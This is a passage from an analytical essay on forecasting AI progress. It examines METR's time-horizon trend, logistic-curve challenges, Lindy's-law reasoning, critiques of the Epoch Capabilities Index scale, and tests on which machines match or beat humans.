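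In September, METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 on five tasks chosen to show whether the model would greatly accelerate AI research. One was a low-budget version of a contest to train a small language model quickly, and another tested reasoning about conceptual arguments.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published a broader update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November. It added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker at tasks that need judgment than at coding. The exponential trend therefore continued past the spring of 2026, when the old suite ran out of long enough tasks.

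### From twelve hours to a month

Kwa and colleagues predicted that within five years AI systems would be able to automate many software tasks that take a person a month. Repeating the calculation with newer numbers puts a one-month horizon in January 2027. A working month is about 167 hours, which is 13.9 times the 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, so the horizon has to double about 3.8 times from February 2026. At 89 days per doubling, that takes 338 days.

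The table repeats the calculation with longer doubling times and with the two ends of METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6. Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of seven months since 2019, while METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggests it may have shortened to four months from 2024.

| Doubling time | Starting from 5 hours | Starting from 12 hours | Starting from 66 hours |
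|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | May 2027 | January 2027 | June 2026 |
| 4 months | October 2027 | May 2027 | July 2026 |
| 7 months | January 2029 | April 2028 | November 2026 |

With the central estimate of 12 hours, the choice of doubling time moves the date by 15 months. With the doubling time fixed at 89 days, the uncertainty about a single model moves it by 11 months. METR published the 89-day figure before correcting a statistical mistake in its measurements on 3 March 2026, so that figure and the 12 hours that Lee reported in April come from slightly different calculations. Still, almost every date in the table is before the end of 2028, so month-long tasks are close if the trend continues at anything like its past rate.

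A system with a one-month time horizon would succeed on half of a set of month-long programming tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which would not make it superintelligent. METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. Horizons in other domains have shown similar exponential growth but differ greatly in length, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Reaching a one-month horizon would support one of the four steps from today's systems to superintelligence, that progress continues, and a small part of another, that it reaches human level across the board.

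AI companies have begun to publish comparable figures for real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often the company's agents completed research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Succeeding on just under half of the two-to-four-hour tasks puts the agents' 50% time horizon well below the 12 hours that METR measured for a model released in February.

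In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) says this refutes the extrapolators. He estimated METR-style horizons for recent models from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. At an 80% success rate, his estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons in OpenAI's internal results and 41 times as long as those in Google's. He also argues that the real-world horizon is growing much more slowly than the benchmark one.

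He is convincing about the gap. A forecaster who reads METR's chart as a list of jobs AI can do badly overestimates what it can do now. But if the gap stayed at a factor of 33, it would only delay a forecast, because real work would lag the benchmark by about five doublings, or 20 months at four months per doubling.

Much therefore depends on whether the gap is growing, and OpenAI's figures support Naam less on that point. Its agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour tasks in March. The length of task they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in those seven months, which is at least as fast as METR's original trend. This assumes that researchers gave the agents a similar mix of tasks in both months. Naam's comparison uses an 80% success rate and starts in June, so the two findings could both be right if the length of task that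 agents can sometimes complete is growing faster than the length they can complete reliably.

### A curve that levels off

The best-known statistical challenge to the exponential reading is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which uses METR's data on the horizons of 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. METR fits a logistic curve to each model's success on tasks of different lengths. Ge and colleagues instead fitted one to the horizons over time, giving a curve that rises slowly, then steeply, then approaches a ceiling.

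A logistic curve is steepest at its inflection point, and growth slows after that. Kwa and colleagues had tried fitting one and reported an inflection far in the future. Ge and colleagues later put it at 6 June 2025, so on their fit growth had already been slowing for eight months when their paper appeared.

They also proposed an explanation. Language models first improved because developers trained larger models on more data. Then, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers trained models to reason step by step before answering. Ge and colleagues treat base ability and reasoning as separate technologies that multiply each other:

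horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The reasoning term is zero for models without this training, and γ₁ and γ₂ set the size of each contribution. In the main version, base ability and reasoning each follow a logistic curve. The fitted inflection points are 21 November 2024 for base ability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. As growth in base ability began to slow, reasoning became the main source of growth, and the total continued to look exponential.

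Ge and colleagues prove that the product of several logistic curves with evenly spaced inflections grows exponentially at first, then at a declining rate as the components flatten one by one, and levels off after the last. Further growth requires a breakthrough that adds another component. They acknowledge that this conclusion is built into the model. The data can affect when the plateau comes, but the choice of logistic components guarantees one.

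They compared five fits by mean squared error in minutes. The last column gives its square root, which is the size of a typical miss.

| Fit | Mean squared error | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simple logistic curve | 27.37 | 5 minutes |
| Two-part model, logistic components | 203.69 | 14 minutes |
| METR's exponential curve | 339.93 | 18 minutes |
| Two-part model, spline components (flexible curves) | 511.80 | 23 minutes |
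| Two-part model, exponential components | 2,874.67 | 54 minutes |

The comparison that appears to strongly favor the logistic curve is lopsided because it uses squared error in minutes, which depends almost entirely on the largest values. On the task suite that Ge and colleagues used, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had one of 173 minutes. Predicting twice the true horizon adds about 29 to the total squared error for GPT-4 and about 30,000 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The fit therefore depends mostly on the few models released in 2025 and very little on those from the previous six years. The 2025 horizons rose roughly in a straight line, as a logistic curve does near its inflection.

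METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so an estimate of twice the true value counts as the same size of error for every model. Whether this is better than minimising errors in minutes depends on whether a doubling or a minute is the more meaningful unit of progress. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no current measure of AI has a meaningful unit of progress.

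The worst result in the table also shows that these errors do not compare the shapes fairly. The two-part model with exponential components becomes METR's exponential curve when its reasoning term is close to zero, so it should be able to fit at least as well, but its error is more than eight times as large. Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to success on individual tasks, and fitted only the simple logistic curve by minimising squared error in minutes. They concede that the comparison is unfair, and that all the errors come from the same data they used to fit the curves.

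The simple logistic curve implies a ceiling of about 200 minutes, a prediction that can be tested against later models. A logistic curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection, which here falls on 6 June 2025. On the same task suite, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and Grok 4 had one of 109 minutes in July, so the curve must have passed through roughly 100 minutes at the inflection.

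Claude Opus 4.5 was already above the curve's 200-minute ceiling when METR added it to the chart on 19 December 2025, seven weeks before the paper's date. Its horizon was 289 minutes, but the confidence interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so this result alone did not refute the curve. Opus 4.6 then reached about 720 minutes and Mythos Preview at least 960. METR's newer suite gives somewhat longer horizons for the same models, but the difference is far too small to explain why these later models exceed 200 minutes.

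The two-part model allowed more growth. Its forecast stays close to METR's long-run trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. That trend has time horizons doubling every seven months, and extending it from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max gives a little over six hours in July. By METR's central estimate, Opus 4.6 already had twice that in February, so progress was faster than both the two-part model and METR's trend predicted.

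Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts were fragile, not to produce a rigorous forecast, and they called continued exponential growth plausible. The failure of their simple curve illustrates their main claim, that data alone cannot rule out either shape, because a curve that typically missed past models by five minutes was wrong by hours within weeks.

METR rejects a logistic fit because it has seen no sign of slowing, and because small changes in early data can produce very different ceilings. That sensitivity is a good reason to doubt any particular ceiling, but it does little to rule out a nearby one. A logistic curve is only 10% below the exponential it started on when it reaches 10% of its ceiling, and only a factor of two below at its inflection, halfway to the ceiling. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 on the newer suite extends about a factor of two on either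 side of the estimate, so no single measurement of that quality could reveal a slowdown before the curve was halfway to its ceiling. Detecting one earlier would take measurements of several successive models.

### How long an unexplained trend should last

The blogger Scott Alexander replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). He accepts that every exponential eventually levels off. Epidemics level off when they run out of people to infect, and the airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engine before stopping at about 3,500 km/h. But he objects that people keep predicting that a trend will end at whatever moment they happen to be looking at it.

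Alexander's older examples are the United Nations' repeated projections that falling birth rates would flatten out and official energy forecasts that repeatedly expected the growth of solar power to slow. Birth rates have kept falling, and solar power has kept growing at the same pace. He ranks the Wharton paper by Ge and colleagues first among these failed forecasts, because the next model released after their analysis was far above their curve.

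Alexander picked these cases because forecasters had predicted the end of a trend too early, so they show that this mistake happens but not how often. Forecasters also make the opposite mistake of expecting a trend to continue for too long, as with the 1960 model that projected an infinite human population in 2026. Alexander himself notes that South Korea's birth rate may have stopped falling last year.

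He argues more generally that if nobody understands a trend, we should expect it to last about as long again as it already has, a rule of thumb called Lindy's law. The reasoning is that we are probably not observing the trend at a special point in its life. If every point is equally likely, there is a 50% chance that the trend is in its first half, in which case it will last at least as long again. By the same reasoning, a trend that has lasted t years has a probability of t / (t + s) of lasting at least another s years.

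Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old. The median expectation is then that the trend lasts another seven years, with a 22% chance (1 − 7/9) that it ends within two. He admits he does not know what the distribution behind this calculation would mean for AI.

The result depends on the starting date. If the relevant trend began with o1-preview in September 2024, it was 20 months old in May 2026, and the chance that it would end within two years was 1 − 20/44, or about 55%.

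Alexander says to count from the last time the trend changed shape, and METR's doubling times suggest that it changed in 2024, so his rule favours this later date for anyone extrapolating the recent, faster growth. The faster trend was about 17 months old when Opus 4.6 appeared. Under the rule, it had a 61% chance of lasting the further 11 months needed to reach month-long tasks in January 2027. If it ended sooner, task length might only go back to doubling every seven months, which would move the date to 2028.

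The seven-year figure is still a fair reply to someone who says, without giving a reason, that AI progress is bound to stop soon. Alexander asks such critics either to offer a model of the process or to explain why they don't use Lindy's law. But a critic who says only that nobody has justified the extrapolation has made no forecast, so they don't need to do either.

### What would justify extending the line

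Critics of extrapolation want to know what causes a trend before they extend it. Ge and colleagues think the forecast depends on whether to expect another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and that answering this requires knowledge of the field. Alexander largely agrees. He says the best way to predict a trend is to understand the process behind it, and suggests Lindy's law for cases where nobody understands it.

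Simple arithmetic may explain part of the trend. Ge and colleagues cite Sinha and colleagues (2025), who showed that small gains in accuracy on single steps can compound into exponential growth in the length of task a model can complete, or its horizon. If a model fails a task whenever it gets any step wrong, 99% accuracy per step gives it an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and 99.5% accuracy gives it the same chance at about 138 steps. Each halving of the error rate doubles the horizon. Horizons can therefore grow exponentially without a sudden leap in intelligence, as long as the error rate keeps falling by the same proportion in each period. This calculation is crude, because real agents can notice and repair mistakes, and it does not explain why the error rate should keep halving.

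The usual answer is that errors may keep falling if developers keep adding computing power and improving algorithms. Genewein and colleagues estimated that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, but nobody has a reliable formula for converting that growth into the length of tasks AI can complete. AI may also have begun to speed up its own development. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best estimate in November 2026 was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier.

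Knowing what causes a trend can also show where it is likely to be weaker. The research organisation Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress and found it in three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Both fields suit reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success, because a computer can check whether an answer is correct. If this training caused the acceleration, there is good reason to extrapolate the faster trend to longer programming tasks, but much less reason to extrapolate it to choosing a research direction, where success may take years to confirm.

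METR's November results fit this explanation, although they cover only a few tasks. When models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached a level METR called "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier, so these abilities are improving too. Nobody has yet fitted a convincing curve to them, and Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects such trends to remain hard to establish.

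## Whether AI capability can be measured on a scale that supports extrapolation

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the combined score that Naam used to estimate time horizons. Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen in nearly a straight line, while METR's time horizon has grown exponentially. The table lists ECI values from Epoch AI and METR's time horizons for the same models.

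| Model | ECI | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 126.2 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 141.8 | 60 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 147.1 | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 150.0 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 155.0 | 719 minutes |

The index rose 5.3 points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 and 5.0 points from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so the two advances are about equal on that scale. Measured in minutes, the second advance is more than eight times as large as the first. A chart of the index therefore suggests steady improvement, while a chart of minutes for the same models suggests an explosion.

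### Order, distance and ratio

The finishing order of a race is an ordinal scale. It ranks the runners but doesn't show how far apart they finished. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which every unit is the same size, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same rise as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero Celsius is only the freezing point of water. Length is a ratio scale because it has a true zero as well as equal units, so a four-metre plank is twice as long as a two-metre one.

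The claim that one model is better than another requires only an ordinal scale. The claim that AI is accelerating requires an interval scale, because it compares the gain in one period with the gain in another. The claim that one model is "ten times better" than another requires a ratio scale.

Suppose the best AI scores 2, 4, 8 and 16 in four successive years. The yearly gains are 2, 4 and 8, so progress is accelerating. The base-2 logarithms of the same scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is steady progress. Taking logarithms again gives 0, 1, 1.58 and 2, which is slowing progress. All three scales put the years in the same order, so we need some other reason to prefer one of them before we can say whether progress is accelerating.

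Gregory Lewis argued in August 2026 that no current measure of AI is well enough justified. According to his Effective Altruism Forum essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, a score has to reflect the thing tested, and the thing tested has to reflect what people care about. Running speed easily meets the first requirement, since it has equal units and a true zero. Faster footballers tend to be better, but a footballer who runs 10% faster is not 10% better at football.

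### How Epoch builds its index

The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope, which controls how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score 59% and 72%. Raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 index points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

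Epoch estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, much as one could rank chess players who have never met by their games against common opponents. The procedure does not use release dates, so Epoch did not build the straight line over time into the estimates.

The unit, on the other hand, is a harmless convention, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling every capability and difficulty while halving the slopes. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the method, fixed the scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so one point is a twentieth of the gap between those two models.

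### Whether the points are equal

Epoch AI's *FAQ* makes the stronger claim that the ECI is linear. In theory, a 10-point rise should be equally "impressive" anywhere on the scale, although other things people care about may not rise at the same rate. If the ECI is linear in this sense, it is an interval scale.

Lewis replies that the equal steps come from the formula. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 27% to 50% is one unit and a rise from 50% to 88% is two. A different curve would space the same scores differently, and the data give little reason to prefer one curve over another. Lewis notes that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted about as well as the logistic curve (an R² of 0.868 against 0.864).

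Lewis concedes that any reasonable choice of curve gives much the same overall picture. He worries more about the benchmarks, because their designers try to separate the current models, so the tests change along with the models they measure. The formula can correct for this only if every benchmark follows the same curve, apart from its position and steepness. Researchers who link school tests for different ages have a similar problem, because children's learning can seem to speed up or slow down with age depending on the method used. Those researchers usually have thousands of pupils and hundreds of questions, whereas Ho and colleagues had 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible pairings.

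The index did poorly on the one rough check of the "equally impressive" claim. Ho and colleagues estimate that GPT-5 may have improved on GPT-4 by twice as much as GPT-4 improved on GPT-3, yet many people found the newer model's advance less impressive. The researchers suggest that the many releases in between softened the impression, or that sparse data made the early estimates unreliable. Either could be true. But if impressions don't count when they disagree with the index, it is unclear what "impressive" adds to the claim.

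The index also assumes that one number can describe a model, which Ho and colleagues say is "of course not the case". They found that Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark, but several did worse than predicted on a benchmark that uses images, where Google's Gemini models did better than predicted. Studies disagree on whether one, two or three separate abilities underlie AI test results, partly because the set of AI systems keeps changing, according to the *ADELE technical blog*. A composite score is still useful, but its trend depends on which abilities the benchmarks cover.

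### Why task length grows exponentially

Lewis plotted the share of METR's tasks that each model completed and found that it rose roughly linearly until about 2024, then linearly at a steeper rate. Each additional 6 percentage points corresponded to about one doubling of the time horizon.

The range of METR's original tasks roughly explains this figure. The tasks range in length from one second to 16 hours, which is nearly 16 doublings. If they are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, and a model completes every task up to its horizon and none beyond it, each doubling of the horizon adds about 6.3% of the tasks. A model that went from completing half of the tasks to completing 80% would have multiplied its horizon by about 30.

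The exponential trend is still an empirical finding. METR measured how long tasks take people, and it could have found that models fail no more often on longer tasks. It is not yet known whether a task that takes twice as long is twice as hard.

Lewis suggests that it isn't, and that the time a person needs grows exponentially with difficulty:

time ∝ 10^(difficulty − ability)

Under this formula, tasks that take people one minute, ten minutes and 100 minutes are equally spaced in difficulty. If a model's ability rises steadily by one of these steps each year, its time horizon grows tenfold each year. The exponential growth would then come from how the time people need increases with a task's difficulty.

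Psychologists' data on how long people take to answer test questions fit this reasonably well. The logarithms of these times usually follow a bell curve, and more able people are faster by a constant factor. Lewis also mentions that METR's engineers were about ten times as fast as outsiders on tasks from maintaining METR's code, but this is weaker evidence because the engineers already knew the code.

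He then considers what would follow if minutes were the right unit of capability. In his figures, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 293 minutes (METR's January table had 320) and Opus 4.6 has one of 719. The gain of 426 minutes from that one update would then exceed all the progress made from the first computers to Opus 4.5 at the end of 2025. On the index, the same update added 5 points, about a sixth of the rise since GPT-4.

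Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend, and its confidence interval is very wide. At an 80% success rate instead of 50%, its gain is only 40% of all earlier progress. But better data would not remove the odd result that one recent advance can match all earlier progress, because in any steady exponential the latest doubling adds as much as everything before it.

This is a good argument against treating the chart as a measure of intelligence, but a weaker one against using it to estimate how much work a system can do unsupervised. If an employer could hand over five-hour jobs last year and twelve-hour jobs this year, the increase is useful even if the change in ability behind it is small.

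The two charts agree much better than they first appear to, because a score that rises by a fixed number of points a year corresponds roughly to a time horizon that doubles at a regular interval. Ho and colleagues found that capability on their scale predicted the logarithm of the time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Epoch's rule of thumb when it launched the index was about 5 points per doubling, and the figure in the table above is closer to 4.

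### Whether progress sped up in 2024

Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the highest ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, though the estimates from before 2023 are very uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports this as a 90% acceleration, along with a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon in October 2024. Newer figures separate reasoning models, which have advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, from other models, which have advanced by 6.

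The usual explanation for the jump in scores is that reasoning models made progress faster. Lewis offers another explanation, that the benchmarks changed at the same time. Many new ones appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly testing what reasoning models do best: mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. He compared slopes and found that the newer benchmarks separated models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If the index began to measure an ability at which the newest models were especially strong, their scores would have jumped even if progress in general had not sped up.

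METR's task suite also combines different kinds of tasks. The shortest quarter are mostly single-step software actions, and most of the rest are longer projects from a different collection. The share of tasks completed starts to rise faster just as models progress from the first set to the second. Errors on single steps compound over a long task, so longer tasks magnify small differences between models. Two models that are 90% and 95% reliable on a single step perform similarly on short tasks, but on a task of ten such steps they succeed 35% and 60% of the time. Steady improvement could therefore look like a speed-up once models reach the longer tasks. METR's old and new suites both combine tasks in this way, so finding a speed-up in both does not rule out that it is an artefact of the task mix.

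Lewis calls the evidence far from conclusive. The newer benchmarks may really be sharper, and the formula may have corrected for this correctly. Benchmarks that are much too easy or too hard for today's models may also seem less sharp only because most tested models score near the top or bottom. He did not re-estimate the index separately on the older and newer benchmarks.

Epoch AI found no acceleration in one of its measures, an index built from WeirdML alone, and each side can explain this. Models get only five attempts at WeirdML's coding problems and no outside tools, and Epoch suggests that developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. On Lewis's account, WeirdML could not show a false acceleration from joining benchmarks together, because it is a single benchmark. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the index might have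 missed a real acceleration. Benchmarks that span many generations of models would help settle the matter, but Epoch says a shortage of them limits its analysis.

Even if Lewis is right, forecasts of longer time horizons might hardly change, because future models will be working on long tasks, where growth has been fast, and the slower growth on single-step actions is already past. His explanation would do more to weaken the argument that AI progress can be expected to speed up again because it has done so once.

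### Replies to the essay

Working time has a practical meaning that index points lack, because employers pay for labour by the hour. Lewis takes this defence seriously but thinks time horizons are only loosely connected to practical value. While the horizon rose from about one hour to five, METR's estimates of AI's effect on programmers' speed ranged from 20% slower to 20% faster, with many caveats. He thinks money is perhaps the least bad measure, because people already know why they care about it.

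One commenter agreed that revenue was a good measure and added that, on its current trend, Anthropic's revenue will equal that of the rest of the world economy in about three years. This extrapolation is absurd even though revenue has equal units and a true zero. A good scale lets a forecaster state a growth rate properly, but it gives no reason to think the growth will last.

Others pointed to how well the measures agree. In the discussion of *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* on the forum LessWrong, one reader compared the correlation between the ECI and time horizons to the way people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Lewis accepted this as partial validation. The correlation supports the claim that some models are more capable than others in general, and therefore supports the first of the four steps towards superintelligence, that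 measured progress is real. But ranking models in the same order does not show how far apart they are, and if both measures share the same distortion, they could agree on the distances and both be wrong.

The organisations behind the measures accept much of this. Epoch says in its FAQ that absolute index values mean nothing on their own, and METR has often warned that results on tidy software tasks do not carry over simply to other work. A commenter on the essay claimed that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with Lewis. Epoch nevertheless treats a change in the index's slope as a sign of faster or slower progress, an inference Lewis rejects. METR relies on a similar inference when it judges how fast a company is improving its AI. According to the website Globaia, METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic took its benchmark trend from Anthropic's own version of the ECI.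 Progress can be called "twice as fast" only if the index's units are equal, so the reliability of that part of the assessment depends on how evenly the index is spaced.

### Where superintelligence would be on the scale

A forecast can avoid some of these problems by predicting a value of the measure itself. "Models will have a one-month time horizon in 2027" will turn out true or false whether one plots minutes, logarithms or index points. The forecaster still has to choose a scale to draw the line, and can reasonably choose the one on which past progress was straight, provided that lines drawn on it have predicted later models well. Lewis replies that this only postpones the difficulty, because somebody still has to work out what a one-month horizon would mean for the world, and the trend doesn't show that.

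Scores become harder to interpret the further they are extrapolated. Ho and colleagues extended their trend line from GPT-5's score of 2.65 to about 4.4 in October 2028. They compared the increase to three more jumps the size of the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5, but conceded that it was unclear what tasks such a system could do. They also converted the projected score into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. We can't tell from either description whether the system would be superintelligent, or even at human level outside the tasks that the benchmarks cover.

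Forecasters disagree about where "superhuman" falls on METR's scale. The AI Futures Project has reasoned that an AI better than people at tasks of every length must have an infinite horizon. A steady exponential never reaches infinity, so the trend would have to bend upwards. A commenter on the project's blog objected that no person does more than about ten years of software engineering in a career, so a ten-year horizon would be enough. Counting a year as twelve working months of 167 hours, that is 10.7 doublings from Claude Opus 4.6, which would take until around September 2029 at four months per doubling. The same steady trend therefore leads to a superhuman programmer in 2029 by the commenter's definition, but never by the AI Futures Project's. Even an AI that outdid a programmer's whole career would still be far from outdoing large organisations at nearly everything.

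No published scale has a marked point for superintelligence. Chalmers's comparison with a mouse relies on distances along a scale that nobody has built. Anyone who dates superintelligence by extending the ECI or the time horizon is therefore also guessing where superintelligence falls on that measure, and the guess may affect the date more than the slope of the line does.

Sceptics who see a slowdown also need a scale with equal units. Benchmark scores have to level off near 100%, regardless of how fast models improve. The logistic curve that Ge and colleagues fitted to METR's data describes a slowdown in the length of tasks models can complete, measured in minutes, but the same progress could be steady when measured in index points. Ranking the models would be enough to reveal a complete halt, because new models would stop beating old ones.

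*AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, another essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, recommends tracking specific milestones and comparing sample outputs instead of reducing progress to a number. One such milestone is a machine beating the best people at a given task. Researchers can check this with a fair contest and a human baseline, without needing a unit of intelligence.

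## Tests on which machines match or beat people

Machines have matched or beaten people on many tests, most of them since 2025. Matching the average person is very different from matching an expert or beating the best in the world, so the table lists which group each machine was compared with.

| Date | Task | System | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Chess | IBM's Deep Blue | Won 3½–2½ | Best in the world: Garry Kasparov |
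| 2017 | Go | DeepMind's AlphaGo | Won 3–0 | Best in the world: Ke Jie |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think | 35 of 42 | Best school pupils: 35 for gold, 42 for the top scorers |
| July 2025 | Same olympiad | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 of 42 (OpenAI's own graders) | As above |
| Summer 2025 | Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest | Mantic's system | Eighth place | Experienced forecasters and amateurs |
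| September 2025 | ICPC programming finals | OpenAI's models | 12 of 12 problems (announced by OpenAI) | Best student team: 11 of 12 |
| June 2026 | Persuasion | Several AI systems | More persuasive than the people | Experts: debate champions and professional canvassers |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | Ordinary people: every task solvable |
| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | No human score on the same problems |
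| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, unfamiliar games | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% or 99.9% | Ordinary people who finished each level: 100% |

OpenAI asked three former medallists to grade its olympiad proofs, while the olympiad's coordinators graded Google DeepMind's. School pupils compete at the olympiad and university students at the ICPC finals. They are among the best of their age, but a machine that beats them may still not match professional mathematicians or engineers.

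Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI persuaded people better than debate champions did and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. No test in the table compares a machine with a large organisation, which is the harder standard for superintelligence.

Human baselines can also be wrong. In 2023 people scored 91% on ConceptARC, a set of abstract puzzles, well ahead of GPT-4, but part of that lead came from how researchers measured the humans. According to the Wikipedia article *Progress in artificial intelligence*, later research found that the answers people drew were right only 73% of the time, while 2025 models scored more than 77%.

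### How long machines took to cross the human range

The research group AI Impacts has studied how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players. Chess took about 49 years, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). Beginners have an Elo rating of around 800 and the highest recorded human rating is 2,882, so programs gained about 42 points a year on average. Go took more than 30 years, ending in 2017, according to the group's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020). AI Impacts also found that programs took about twenty years to get from beginner to high professional level in the video game StarCraft.

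Progress in image classification was faster. Programs took over 14 years to match an untrained person but only three more to match a trained one, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020).

Programs kept improving after they reached human level in chess, Go and image classification. By 2020, AI Impacts could count 11 years of further improvement in chess, three in Go and five in image classification. This fits the theoretical case that the human level is not special. But according to the follow-up project *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, AI Impacts had asked about intellectual skills "where machines have surpassed humans", so a task on which programs had stalled just below human level would not have qualified. Games also suit machines unusually well because programs can learn by playing against themselves.

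Chess and Go programs improved gradually, taking decades to cover the large gap between a beginner and a champion. This counts against the expectation that AI will go from average to unbeatable within weeks.

Some tests leave little room above human level. Freedom to Tinker (2018), a technology policy blog, described tasks such as image recognition, where the human error rate stays the same while the machine's falls exponentially and drops below it. Suppose people get 5% of answers wrong, and a program's error rate starts at 20% and halves every year. The program matches them after two years and is down to 1.25% after four. Even with no errors, it would beat them by only five percentage points, so a test like this can show that AI has reached human level but not that it has gone far beyond.

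### The first-step fallacy and the missing ingredient

A critic can accept every result in the table and still deny that machines are on the way to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who criticised AI research from the 1960s onwards, argued this in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (2012). He objected to the assumption that early successes lie on a continuous path to human intelligence, and that any improvement in a program is therefore a step towards it. His brother Stuart had compared this assumption to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

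Dreyfus was thinking of programs written around 1970 that could reason about tiny artificial worlds, such as a table with some coloured blocks on it. Researchers expected to extend these programs step by step to the everyday world. They had learned nothing from the blocks about the problem that stopped them, which was that nobody knew how to give a machine the common sense to tell which of countless facts matter in a given situation.

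According to the missing-ingredient argument, which one of Trötzmüller's interviewees used against GPT-3, if today's systems lack an ability that general intelligence requires, improving their other abilities brings general intelligence no closer. Deep Blue, for example, won at chess by searching about 200 million positions a second, and searching 400 million would have brought it no closer to holding a conversation. The argument also explains why the same system can win a programming contest and then fail at something a child can do. Critics can make this argument without predicting that any performance trend will level off.

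The argument is testable only if critics say, before the next result, what the ability is and how to recognise a system that has it. Dreyfus wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess, and in 1967 he lost to one called Mac Hack. The loss did not refute his philosophy, because he had been describing existing programs, but it showed how quickly an observation about what machines cannot do can go out of date.

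Yann LeCun still makes the argument. In September 2026 the French magazine Alliancy quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He thinks machines need a model of how the physical world behaves, learned from video and other sensory data rather than mainly from text. He left Meta to start a company that works on such models.

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the programming library Keras, thought machines lacked a different ability, that of learning something new efficiently, and unlike most critics he built a test for it. The Effective Altruism Forum post *François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* summarises an August 2024 talk in which he argued that language models could not scale to general intelligence and that their apparent progress in weak areas came from superficial fixes. The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*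 reports that he thinks the field has blurred the line between memorised skill and general intelligence.

### How quickly the ARC-AGI tests fell

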